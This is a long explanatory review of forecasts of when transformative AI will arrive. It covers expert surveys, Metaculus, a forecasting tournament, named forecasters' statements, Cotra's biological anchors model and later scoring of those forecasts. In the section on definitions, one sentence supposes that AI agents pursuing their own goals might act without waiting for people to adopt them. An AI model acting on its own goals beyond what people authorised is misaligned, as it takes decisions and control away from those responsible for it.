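# "Timelines to Transformative AI: an investigation", Convergence Analysis's 2024 review of AI forecasts

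## What the review set out to do and how it was made

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of capability. Some forecasters survey AI researchers, some pool the guesses of volunteers on a forecasting website, and a few build quantitative models. Zershaaneh Qureshi's *Timelines to Transformative AI* reviews these forecasts. Qureshi wrote it for Convergence Analysis, a ten-person research institute that studies how AI might develop and how society should respond. She published it on 26 March 2024 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a related site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.

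The institute's AI Clarity team wanted the review for its scenario planning, which means testing a strategy against several plausible futures instead of betting on one predicted future. To build the scenarios, a planner picks uncertain features of the world that affect the choice of strategy (the team calls them strategic parameters) and gives each a few possible values. The arrival date of advanced AI is one such parameter. In Convergence Analysis's February 2024 post *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, Corin Katzke combines three values for it (about 5 years, about 20 years, and "business as usual") with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. The combinations matter because the parameters interact. Twenty years of preparation looks better than five when timing is considered alone, but an early arrival might be better if AI turned out to be easy to make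 safe.

Katzke argued for this method on the grounds that AI forecasts are unreliable. AI experts disagree widely and change their answers with the wording of the question, and in a 2019 tournament on AI progress the pooled forecasts only narrowly beat chance. The same team still collected forecasts because a planner who trusts no single date has to decide which scenarios deserve effort. The team's research agenda, *AI Clarity* (Bullock, Katzke and colleagues, 2024), put arrival within a decade among the most treacherous possibilities because society would have little time. The team therefore needed Qureshi to judge whether early arrival was plausible enough to plan for.

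### What is supposed to arrive

Qureshi defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI capable of changing society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition doesn't specify what kind of system this would be. Justin Bullock and Elliot Mckernon had explained the choice in a companion post for Convergence Analysis. They wrote that a narrow system could transform society without matching people at most things, for example by revolutionising energy production or helping a malicious person spread a lethal virus.

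Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability to match people across most intellectual tasks, though authors differ on how capable it must be. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines it as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. On a Google DeepMind scale that Bullock and Mckernon discuss, "competent" AI outperforms half of skilled adults.

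Two more terms come from surveys of AI researchers by the organisation AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers gave dates for the two that are decades apart, although the definitions sound nearly identical.

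Each of these milestones can be dated to when a laboratory has a system with the necessary capability or to when society changes. The second date comes later, after developers have released the system, other firms have built products on it and people have altered how they work. Qureshi uses the first date, so a sufficiently capable system sitting unused in a laboratory counts as TAI. Grace and colleagues likewise told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Bullock and Mckernon's definition is "AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society", which, read literally, excludes the unused system. Elsewhere in the same post, they did separate the two dates, and added that the gap might be short because people adopt new technologies faster than they once did and AI agents pursuing their own goals might not wait for anyone to adopt them.

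Many forecasters do not predict TAI itself, so Qureshi pools forecasts for all of these milestones, reasoning that reaching any of them would mean that TAI had arrived or was very near. An AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would be transformative, but AI could also be transformative without meeting that standard. A forecast for HLMI is therefore closer to a latest date for TAI than to a best guess, and a collection of such forecasts will tend to give dates that are too late if read as forecasts of TAI.

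### Median predictions and short timelines

Most of the review's numbers are years with probabilities attached. For example, the summary table that Convergence Analysis published with it includes a 2019 survey of experts by Zhang and colleagues about when AI would do 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The table gives a 10% chance by 2034, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107. Qureshi calls the 50% year, here 2060, the median prediction. The term also covers surveys that ask each person for a single year, where it means the middle answer.

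This is convenient, but it leaves out most of the forecast. In the example, the 50% year comes 26 years after the 10% year, and the 90% year comes 47 years after that, so the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The 10% year, which matters most to someone planning for an early arrival, is also lost.

Qureshi's first definition of a short timeline is arrival within about 15 years, which from March 2024 means by about 2039. A person "takes short timelines seriously" by giving that outcome more than 5 or 10%, explicitly or by implication. This is a low bar: someone 85% sure that TAI will not arrive by 2039 clears it. (The word loosens later in the review to mean the lower end of a 40-year range, and tightens to arrival by 2035 in Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, the 2025 follow-up.)

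### How Qureshi chose the forecasts

The AI Clarity team drew up an initial list of sources, and Qureshi added more while writing, following leads from the findings as time allowed. The review covers surveys of experts and the public, a forecasting tournament, two quantitative models, statements by thirteen named people, and the pooled forecasts of Metaculus. Qureshi did not attempt to make it comprehensive.

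Metaculus is a forecasting platform where anyone can sign up and submit a probability. The site scores each forecaster in a way meant to reward honest answers, and its "community prediction" combines all the individual forecasts with weights that depend on time. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says the platform is not a prediction market, though people often mistake it for one. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts on an outcome, and the price serves as the forecast.

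Qureshi used a looser process to choose the named people, and described it in the EA Forum comments. Starting from a list of well-known people in the field, Qureshi looked for any prediction each had made in the last few years, checked the results for missing demographic groups or opinions, and repeated the process. A reader had objected that the selection was skewed towards people already known to effective altruists and the related rationalist community, and that this group is far more likely than sceptics to put numbers on its views. The reader also wrote that it felt weird to see Robin Hanson, an economist, alongside top AI researchers.

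Qureshi conceded much of this. The first list had leaned heavily one way, probably because newcomers to AI safety first hear about the people who worry about AI risk. Hanson, who thinks human-level AI is at least a century off, was included to represent the other position. Qureshi added that the personal views were not meant to carry the same weight as the surveys or the models.

Adding a sceptic by hand shows that the sceptical view exists, but not how common it is. That matters because one of the review's findings, that most median predictions fall within a certain range, is a count. Two other sceptics in the table, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, gave no dates, so a count of medians cannot include them.

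### Why the rows do not line up

Qureshi gives five reasons not to compare the rows of the summary table directly.

1. The milestones differ. A forecaster asked about every human task should name a later year than one asked about 90% of them.
2. A date may refer to development or to use. Qureshi reads every row as development, but some respondents and interviewees may have meant the other thing.
3. The formats differ. Some forecasters name the years at which they reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others give probabilities for fixed years such as 2030, 2050 and 2100.
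4. Some forecasts have no probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, treated 3 to 16 years as plausible and 50 as implausible, and no median follows from that.
5. Groups combine their members' answers in different ways. One survey takes the middle year, and another averages its respondents' whole probability curves. A plain average of the years comes out later than the middle one, because a respondent can name a year centuries away but cannot name one in the past.

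The third reason is that the format of a question changes the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely HLMI was by fixed years, and asked others in which year it would reach fixed probabilities. The 50% year was twice as far away with fixed years as with fixed probabilities. Converting every row to one format afterwards would not remove that difference.

### Epoch's earlier review

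The rows can still be converted, and Qureshi points readers to an earlier review that tried to do so. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) wrote *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* for the research group Epoch AI fourteen months before. It compares ten forecasts, five from explicit models and five from human judgement.

For each forecast, Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that can trail off over centuries, to the known pairs of year and probability. The curve gives a probability for any year, including years the forecaster never mentioned, but some of these probabilities can be implausible. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had given TAI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted its curve to only the last two figures. The curve gave a 24% chance by 2030 and reached 10% in 2024, which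 is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's estimate for 2036. Epoch warned that the fit would miss important aspects of his beliefs.

Eight staff members then rated the forecasts. For a model they judged how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and for a forecaster, how likely that person or group was to be well calibrated. Epoch used the average ratings as weights, *w*, and combined the models by a simple weighted sum:

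P(TAI by year *t*) = *w*₁P₁(*t*) + *w*₂P₂(*t*) + … + *w*₅P₅(*t*)

Epoch took a weighted average of the models' forecasts because the models start from rival assumptions, and each weight can represent the probability that a model's assumptions hold. A human judgement is already someone's overall view, so Epoch combined these using the geometric mean of the odds. With equal weights, forecasts of 10% and 50% have a simple average of 30%. Their odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, which have a geometric mean of 1 to 3, giving a combined probability of 25%.

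The combined median was 2045 for the judgements and 2089 for the models. Epoch advised treating the combined results with great caution, since those for the models depended heavily on the weights and even more on the method of combination. Its staff also disagreed about the weights, with individual ratings for the most trusted model ranging from 0.14 to 0.83. Making the forecasts comparable therefore required a good deal of subjective judgement, which Qureshi avoided by leaving the rows as they were.

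Qureshi's list leaves out Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records whose median was 2043. Among the judgement-based forecasts in Epoch's list, Epoch's staff gave Samotsvety's the most weight. Qureshi learned only from a comment on the EA Forum that the team expected advanced AI sooner than the experts in the tournament did. The list has larger omissions among forecasts that put advanced AI later.

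| Model in Epoch's review | What it extrapolates | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | computing power, against estimates drawn from biology | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | the record of failure to build AGI so far | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | past shifts to far better modes of economic production | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | the rate of major discoveries in AI | after 3000 | 0.03 |
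| Whole brain emulation | progress towards simulating a human brain | 2064 | 0.03 |

Epoch calls the first and last of these inside-view models, because they are based on detailed trends in the inputs to a particular technology. The other three are outside-view models, which use the frequency of events of the same general kind. Qureshi's review includes only one of the five, biological anchors, along with the Direct Approach, a newer inside-view model from Epoch. Qureshi acknowledges making no concerted effort to find models that don't assume more computing power will bring more capability, and says such a model is difficult to construct, though Tom Davidson had constructed one three years earlier.

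Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who learns each year only how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI does not yet exist. One way for that person to estimate the chance of AGI is to treat each year as a failed trial and apply Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after *n* straight failures at 1/(*n* + 2). By 2020, after 64 failures, the chance is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% over the sixteen years to the end of 2036. But the rule also implies an absurd 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research.

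Davidson fixes this by choosing the first-year chance based on comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. If that chance is 1/*X*, the chance after *n* failures becomes 1/(*X* + *n*) in the simplest version. Davidson's central choice of 1/300 gives 1/364 for the next year and about 4% by 2036. Counting trials by researchers' working years or by computing power raises the figure, because both are growing fast and so each year contains more trials. Davidson combines the three ways of counting, reserves some probability for AGI being impossible, and arrives at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Even the most generous settings give only 35% by 2100, so the median falls after 2100 in every version.

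Davidson's estimate is a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at the state of AI, and he meant readers to update it on further evidence. It does not show that AGI was far off in 2024. If Qureshi had included it, the medians would have looked less tightly clustered. It would have weakened the case for taking short timelines seriously much less, because an 8% chance by 2036 is already above the lower of Qureshi's two thresholds.

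### Main findings

Qureshi found that most of the recent median predictions put transformative AI, or something like it, 10 to 40 years away. Forecasts had generally moved earlier over the preceding few years, though they showed no clear trend over several decades. The assumption that neural networks will keep improving with more computing power gave some further support to early dates. Qureshi concluded that short timelines were plausible enough to deserve serious research and real weight in strategic planning, but warned against basing any important decision on a single forecast.

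## The forecasts made by people: surveys, a tournament, a platform and named individuals

Most of the forecasts behind Qureshi's 10-to-40-year range are judgements, in which a person gave a date or a probability without having to explain how they reached it. The largest collection comes from the AI Impacts survey of October 2023. Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues, almost four times as many as in their 2022 survey.

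### How the survey turns answers into a date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Among those who had to name years for HLMI, the middle answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs, as Epoch AI did in its earlier review, and then averaged the curves year by year:

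F(*t*) = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)] / *n*

Here Fᵢ(*t*) is the chance of arrival by year *t* on respondent *i*'s curve. If three researchers' curves give 5%, 10% and 90% for 2040, the combined chance is the average, 35%. The headline date is the year the averaged curve crosses 50%.

For HLMI, the averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% year had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved only one year earlier over those six years, then thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. Forecasts for concrete tasks moved much less. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% year moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a task that researchers expect within ten years cannot move thirteen years earlier.

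Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reexamined the individual answers to see how much the method matters. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Averaging across respondents mostly removes such distortions.

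The method of combining the curves matters more. In the example above, the mean is 35% but the median, or middle value, is 10%, because one confident researcher pulls the mean up. In the real data, the mean is also above the median in the early years, but later a minority of doubters pulls it below. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very little confidence that it was an improvement.

### Two dates for what looks like one event

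Grace and colleagues asked other respondents the same broad question about occupations instead of tasks. In aggregate, these respondents gave full automation of labour (FAOL) a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the equivalent date for HLMI. In the 2022 survey, the FAOL date was 2164.

The order of the dates is also strange, because the researchers put HLMI decades before FAOL in all three surveys. According to a LessWrong post, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Katja Grace meant "task" so generally that any occupation counts as one complicated task. Machines that can do every task can then do every occupation, so HLMI should arrive no earlier than FAOL.

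The gap appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting did not produce it. Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of arrival gave a median of 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. Those asked for the chance of arrival within 20 years gave a median of 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

Qureshi printed both dates but gave the FAOL answers little weight. He suspected that the word "automation" made some respondents think of machines at work throughout the economy, when the question was only whether such machines could be built. Qureshi also argued that HLMI is already demanding enough to count as transformative AI, so the HLMI date is enough for a TAI forecast.

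The suspicion about wording could be right, but the evidence for it is weak. Both questions included the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, and the FAOL definition refers to machines that "could be built". More importantly, the FAOL respondents had just estimated dates for four individual occupations under the same wording, and the word "automatable" did not lead them to put those dates a century away. For retail sales, the middle respondent gave a 50% chance within 20 years, even in the format that produces later dates.

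Something about the question on *all* occupations seems to have caused the gap. Just before it, respondents had to think of a job that would be among the last to become automatable, which may have led them to focus on the hardest cases. Grace and colleagues also note that only the HLMI respondents read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but they say they do not know what explains the gap.

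Qureshi's other argument does not help much. If the two definitions describe nearly the same event, the later forecasts are also evidence about when it will happen, and discarding them means choosing the earlier of two estimates for that event.

One independent reason to lean towards the earlier reading comes from another question by Grace and colleagues, who asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started in it. Extending that rate forward gives a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each answer covers a single area, and the slowest area determines when machines can do everything. The method is also erratic. Robin Hanson informally asked about 15 experts a similar question between 2012 and 2017, and extrapolating from their answers gives 372 years.

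The choice affects Qureshi's main finding. Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight, took medians and arrived at 2073, which is outside the 10-to-40-year range. Its effect on the case for short timelines is less clear. Even the averaged FAOL curve reaches 10% by 2037, which meets Qureshi's threshold for taking short timelines seriously, but it does so because a confident minority raises the average. The forecast of the typical researcher who answered about occupations would not meet the threshold.

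Articles that quote a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh also gave the date for FAOL.

### Other surveys and Metaculus

Qureshi presented the AI Impacts results alongside three older surveys of experts, by Müller and Bostrom, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues. The review also included two surveys of the public, by the Sentience Institute in the United States and the polling firm Public First in the United Kingdom, as well as the community prediction on Metaculus.

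| Group | Asked | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by, or median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, experts | 2012–13 | most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, experts | 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2043 | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, experts | 2019 | 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | 2034 | 2060 |
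| Sentience Institute, US public | 2023 | AGI | – | 2025 |
| Sentience Institute, US public | 2023 | human-level AI; superintelligence | – | 2028 for both |
| Public First, UK public | 2023 | AGI | – | 2030–2039 |
| Metaculus | February 2023 | AGI | – | 2041 |
| Metaculus | February 2024 | AGI | – | 2031 |

The oldest survey has an earlier 50% year than the two that followed it and the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The surveys worded their questions differently, so it is hard to say how much opinion changed. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran theirs as a follow-up to the 2016 AI Impacts survey but altered many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The ten-year jump on Metaculus is easier to interpret because the same platform produced both figures, a year apart.

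The American answers are hard to take as considered forecasts, because the median respondent expected AGI in two years, then both human-level AI and superintelligence three years after that.

### The tournament

Superforecasters were the main group in the review that expected transformative AI to arrive later. They have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to forecast threats to humanity up to 2100.

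A forecast of AGI is hard to score because people will argue over whether a given system qualifies. The organisers therefore asked for the probability that the statement "Nick Bostrom believes that AGI exists" would be true by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, and it is easier to establish what he believes than whether AGI exists.

The organisers still needed a way to reward forecasts about 2100. They asked participants to predict what other forecasters would answer, and rewarded them for the accuracy of those predictions. This gives participants a reason to think hard now, assuming that careful forecasters will converge on the truth. If they converge on a shared mistake instead, the method rewards them just as much.

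| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| Experts on particular risks | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 10% | 48% | 90% |
| Samotsvety | 31% | 63% | 81% |

The last row is not from the tournament but from Pablo Stafforini's comment beneath Convergence Analysis's review. Many members of the Samotsvety team are also superforecasters, yet they gave AGI a higher chance by 2030 and 2050 than either group of experts did, though a lower one by 2100. They were forecasting AGI itself rather than Bostrom's opinion of it, but that could hardly explain the difference between 1% and 31%. People with good records in short-term forecasting can evidently still disagree widely about AI.

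Qureshi was reluctant to choose between the superforecasters and the experts. The institute itself had said that superforecasters have no track record on questions with long horizons, and a follow-up study failed to bring the two sides closer on existential risks. Qureshi pointed out that even the superforecasters expected AGI this century, but that doesn't help someone deciding how much to prepare for 2030, because the two sides' forecasts for that year differ by a factor of about ten.

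### Named individuals

Qureshi divided the thirteen named people into those who took short timelines seriously and those who objected to them. The first group was larger and included several people who had recently shortened their timelines. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, moved her own median estimate to 2040 in 2022 and gave a 15% chance by 2030. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, having earlier thought it "decades to centuries" away. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, shortened his estimate from 20–50 years to 20 years or less. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, also in this group, has predicted 2029 since 1999.

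The earliest dates came from company leaders. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI was possible in four or five years, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave about even odds of human-level AI within two or three, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia expected AI to be "fairly competitive" with people within five. Qureshi noted that these leaders may gain financially from exaggerating the pace, and that they run the companies trying to build the technology, so their dates are partly targets. Yann LeCun, a sceptic, had made the same accusation of self-interest.

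### How such forecasters have done

Nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI for 2047, but the same kinds of people have also made forecasts one or two years ahead, and the dates for several of those have passed.

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most respondents were early in their careers in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts were good on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 88% on a test of real software repairs, where the best model reached 80.9%, and 62% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the best reached 82%. Their forecasts of AI's effects on the world were less accurate. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI,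 Anthropic and xAI was $30.4 billion, almost double the forecast of $16 billion, and about 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, compared with a forecast of 2%.

The most useful result for timelines is that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much they can infer from the benchmarks. If one side's forecasts are accurate for a year, that is therefore only weak evidence against the other side's timelines.

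By late 2026, forecasters had more consistently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Todd himself had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of his fellow panellists expected, but models reached 94% by September.

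The largest error was about mathematics. In another survey, in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The respondents, like those in the 2023 survey, had published at leading AI conferences, which suggests that the 2047 date for HLMI may also be too late. This is only weak evidence, because mathematics is easier to check automatically than most of the work HLMI would have to do.

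Todd also found that the cautious majority of forecasters were right in one respect, since they expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now and there has been none. Qureshi's definition dates TAI from when the capability exists, not from when it is used, so errors about capability count for more under it. The same forecasters would score better under a definition that requires the economy to change first.

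Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, turned out to be fairly close. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

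### The newest forecasts

The median forecast on Metaculus has changed little since the review. It was 2031 in February 2024, and it was still 2031 in 2025, according to the published version of Grace and colleagues' paper.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. This definition is easier to meet than HLMI in that it excludes physical work and allows a higher cost, but it demands more skill.

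Critics have also disputed the wording of an earlier LEAP question, which described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and had panellists choose the one that best represented their views. They objected that even the slowest scenario included contested advances, such as robots doing household chores, so panellists who expected less had no option that matched their view. They also pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as the chance that each scenario would happen, when they were the chance that it would be the best match of the three. The institute revised its report. Others doubted that the wording had distorted the results much, since panellists could give very low forecasts on other questions, where the same bias would have to show up.

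Some individuals now forecast dates much earlier than 2050. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder, AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In November he and his colleagues responded to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff, would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There’s No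 Time*).

An automated researcher is narrower than LEAP's AGI, which explains part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but not most of it. Mowshowitz, like the AI Futures Project, expects an automated researcher to build its own successors, so that AI able to do all white-collar work follows quickly. Anyone who believed that would not put LEAP's AGI two decades later. LEAP's panel also answered months before METR's estimate appeared.

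### Dates that have already passed

A few of the dates in Qureshi's table have now passed. The American public's median for AGI was 2025. The two to three years Amodei forecast ended in 2026, though he had given only even odds. Müller and Bostrom's experts gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2022, so its not arriving by then does not refute their forecast.

Whether the American public was wrong depends on what it meant by AGI. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house, so software that wrote every program and proved every theorem would not qualify, though it might well meet LEAP's definition. Undefined terms are still a problem in forecasts. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 edition with the prediction "AGI 2027" but, as Lee points out, did not define AGI.

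## The two models that turn computing power into dates

Two of the forecasts in Qureshi's table come from models, so a reader can trace how each date follows from its assumptions and change the numbers. Both models rest on the scaling hypothesis, the assumption that neural networks will reach any level of capability mainly through more computing power. Qureshi's version gives better data and methods a smaller role. The main evidence in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT series of language models. From GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, OpenAI kept the design largely the same but used far more compute, and each model was much more capable than the last. People who reject the hypothesis tend to expect TAI later, because they think scaling will stop working or become too expensive and researchers will first have to find a different approach.

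If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster needs two estimates, which Qureshi calls E1 and E2. E1 is the training compute that would be enough for TAI with current methods, and E2 is how long developers will take to get that much. Forecasters can estimate E2 by extrapolating budgets and chip prices. E1 is harder to estimate because nobody had trained a transformative model and measured the compute it used, and the two models differ on E1.

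### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it took to produce a human brain. For scale, the most compute-intensive training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP.

The answer depends on when the brain's "training" began. If it began at birth, a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) uses 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI models learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. For training that began with the first animals that had neurons, Cotra assumed 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, for 10¹⁶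 seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The other four anchors use the brain's processing speed and estimate the training separately:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the computation the model performs per second of experience, which Cotra put at 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. *D* is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). *H* is the effective horizon length, the seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. With a horizon of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, and roughly 10¹⁴ examples, the product of the three is about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

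Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to handle customer service calls gets useful feedback within minutes, but one learning new skills over months might need examples that last months, unless what it learns on short tasks carries over to long ones. She therefore used short, medium and long horizons. The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, but it gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, so the model needs far fewer examples.

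| Anchor | Cotra's median FLOP | Figure in Qureshi's review | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Qureshi's figures are lower for five of the six anchors. For the human lifetime, Qureshi gives the brain's total computation before Cotra's adjustments. In one of those adjustments, which applied to every anchor, Cotra ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and discounted figures up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if a training run of AlphaStar's size could produce TAI, some company would already have done it.

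The weights add up to 90%, and Qureshi doesn't explain the other 10%. Cotra reserved it for the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough with 2020 methods, and assumed that in that case TAI would not arrive this century. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

### From a compute requirement to a year

Cotra turned these requirements into dates by projecting effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, she expected rapid growth until 2025 and then three slower trends. Algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a limit that varies by anchor. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it fell about a million-fold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two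 years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

A simplified version shows how much the growth rate matters. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then:

years needed = orders of magnitude to close / log₁₀ *g*

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander put the growth Cotra had expected at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. A gap of ten orders of magnitude would close in about 18 years at the first rate and about 10 at the second.

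Cotra's full model gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. The median is later than the example's 2038 (eighteen years from 2020) mainly because growth slows. Her trends after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate ten orders of magnitude take 26 years. (Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in compute before any algorithmic gains, so using it for Cotra's expectation may be a slip.) Once spending reaches its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as GDP. The gap is also wider than in the example, with more than eleven orders of magnitude between AlphaStar and the medium-horizon anchor. Finally, 10% of the probability is on no TAI this century, so the anchors have to supply 50 of the other 90 points to reach the median.

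The ceilings also explain why the curve flattens late in the century. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* calculates that algorithmic gains end after about 45 years and price cuts after about 50, which leaves only GDP growth.

The date is much less sensitive to the anchors than their enormous range suggests. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a requirement 1,000 times larger delays TAI by only about five years. Qureshi cites a calculation by Alexander that assumes slower growth and puts all the weight on any one of four of the anchors, and the median still falls between 2030 and 2070. An error in the growth rate, by contrast, compounds every year.

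When Cotra announced the report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its specific estimates as "very much in flux" and asked people not to circulate the key graphics widely.

### Yudkowsky's objection, and what went wrong

Yudkowsky thought forecasts shouldn't be based on the brain. Machines use energy very differently from animals, and he expected them to use computation differently too, so the amount evolution needed would be a poor guide to the amount an engineer needs. In an earlier essay on the dispute, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander illustrated the point with planes, which don't flap their wings. Qureshi added that evolution's computation also produced every other animal, which an AI developer doesn't need to do.

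One could reply that the model can account for all this as algorithmic progress, using a faster rate of improvement if machines turn out to need a thousandth of the computation. Qureshi thought this would work if efficiency improved smoothly, but took Yudkowsky to be warning about a sudden jump caused by a new kind of algorithm. A modeller can't include such a jump without knowing when it will come, which is a problem for any quantitative model of AI progress, including those not based on biology.

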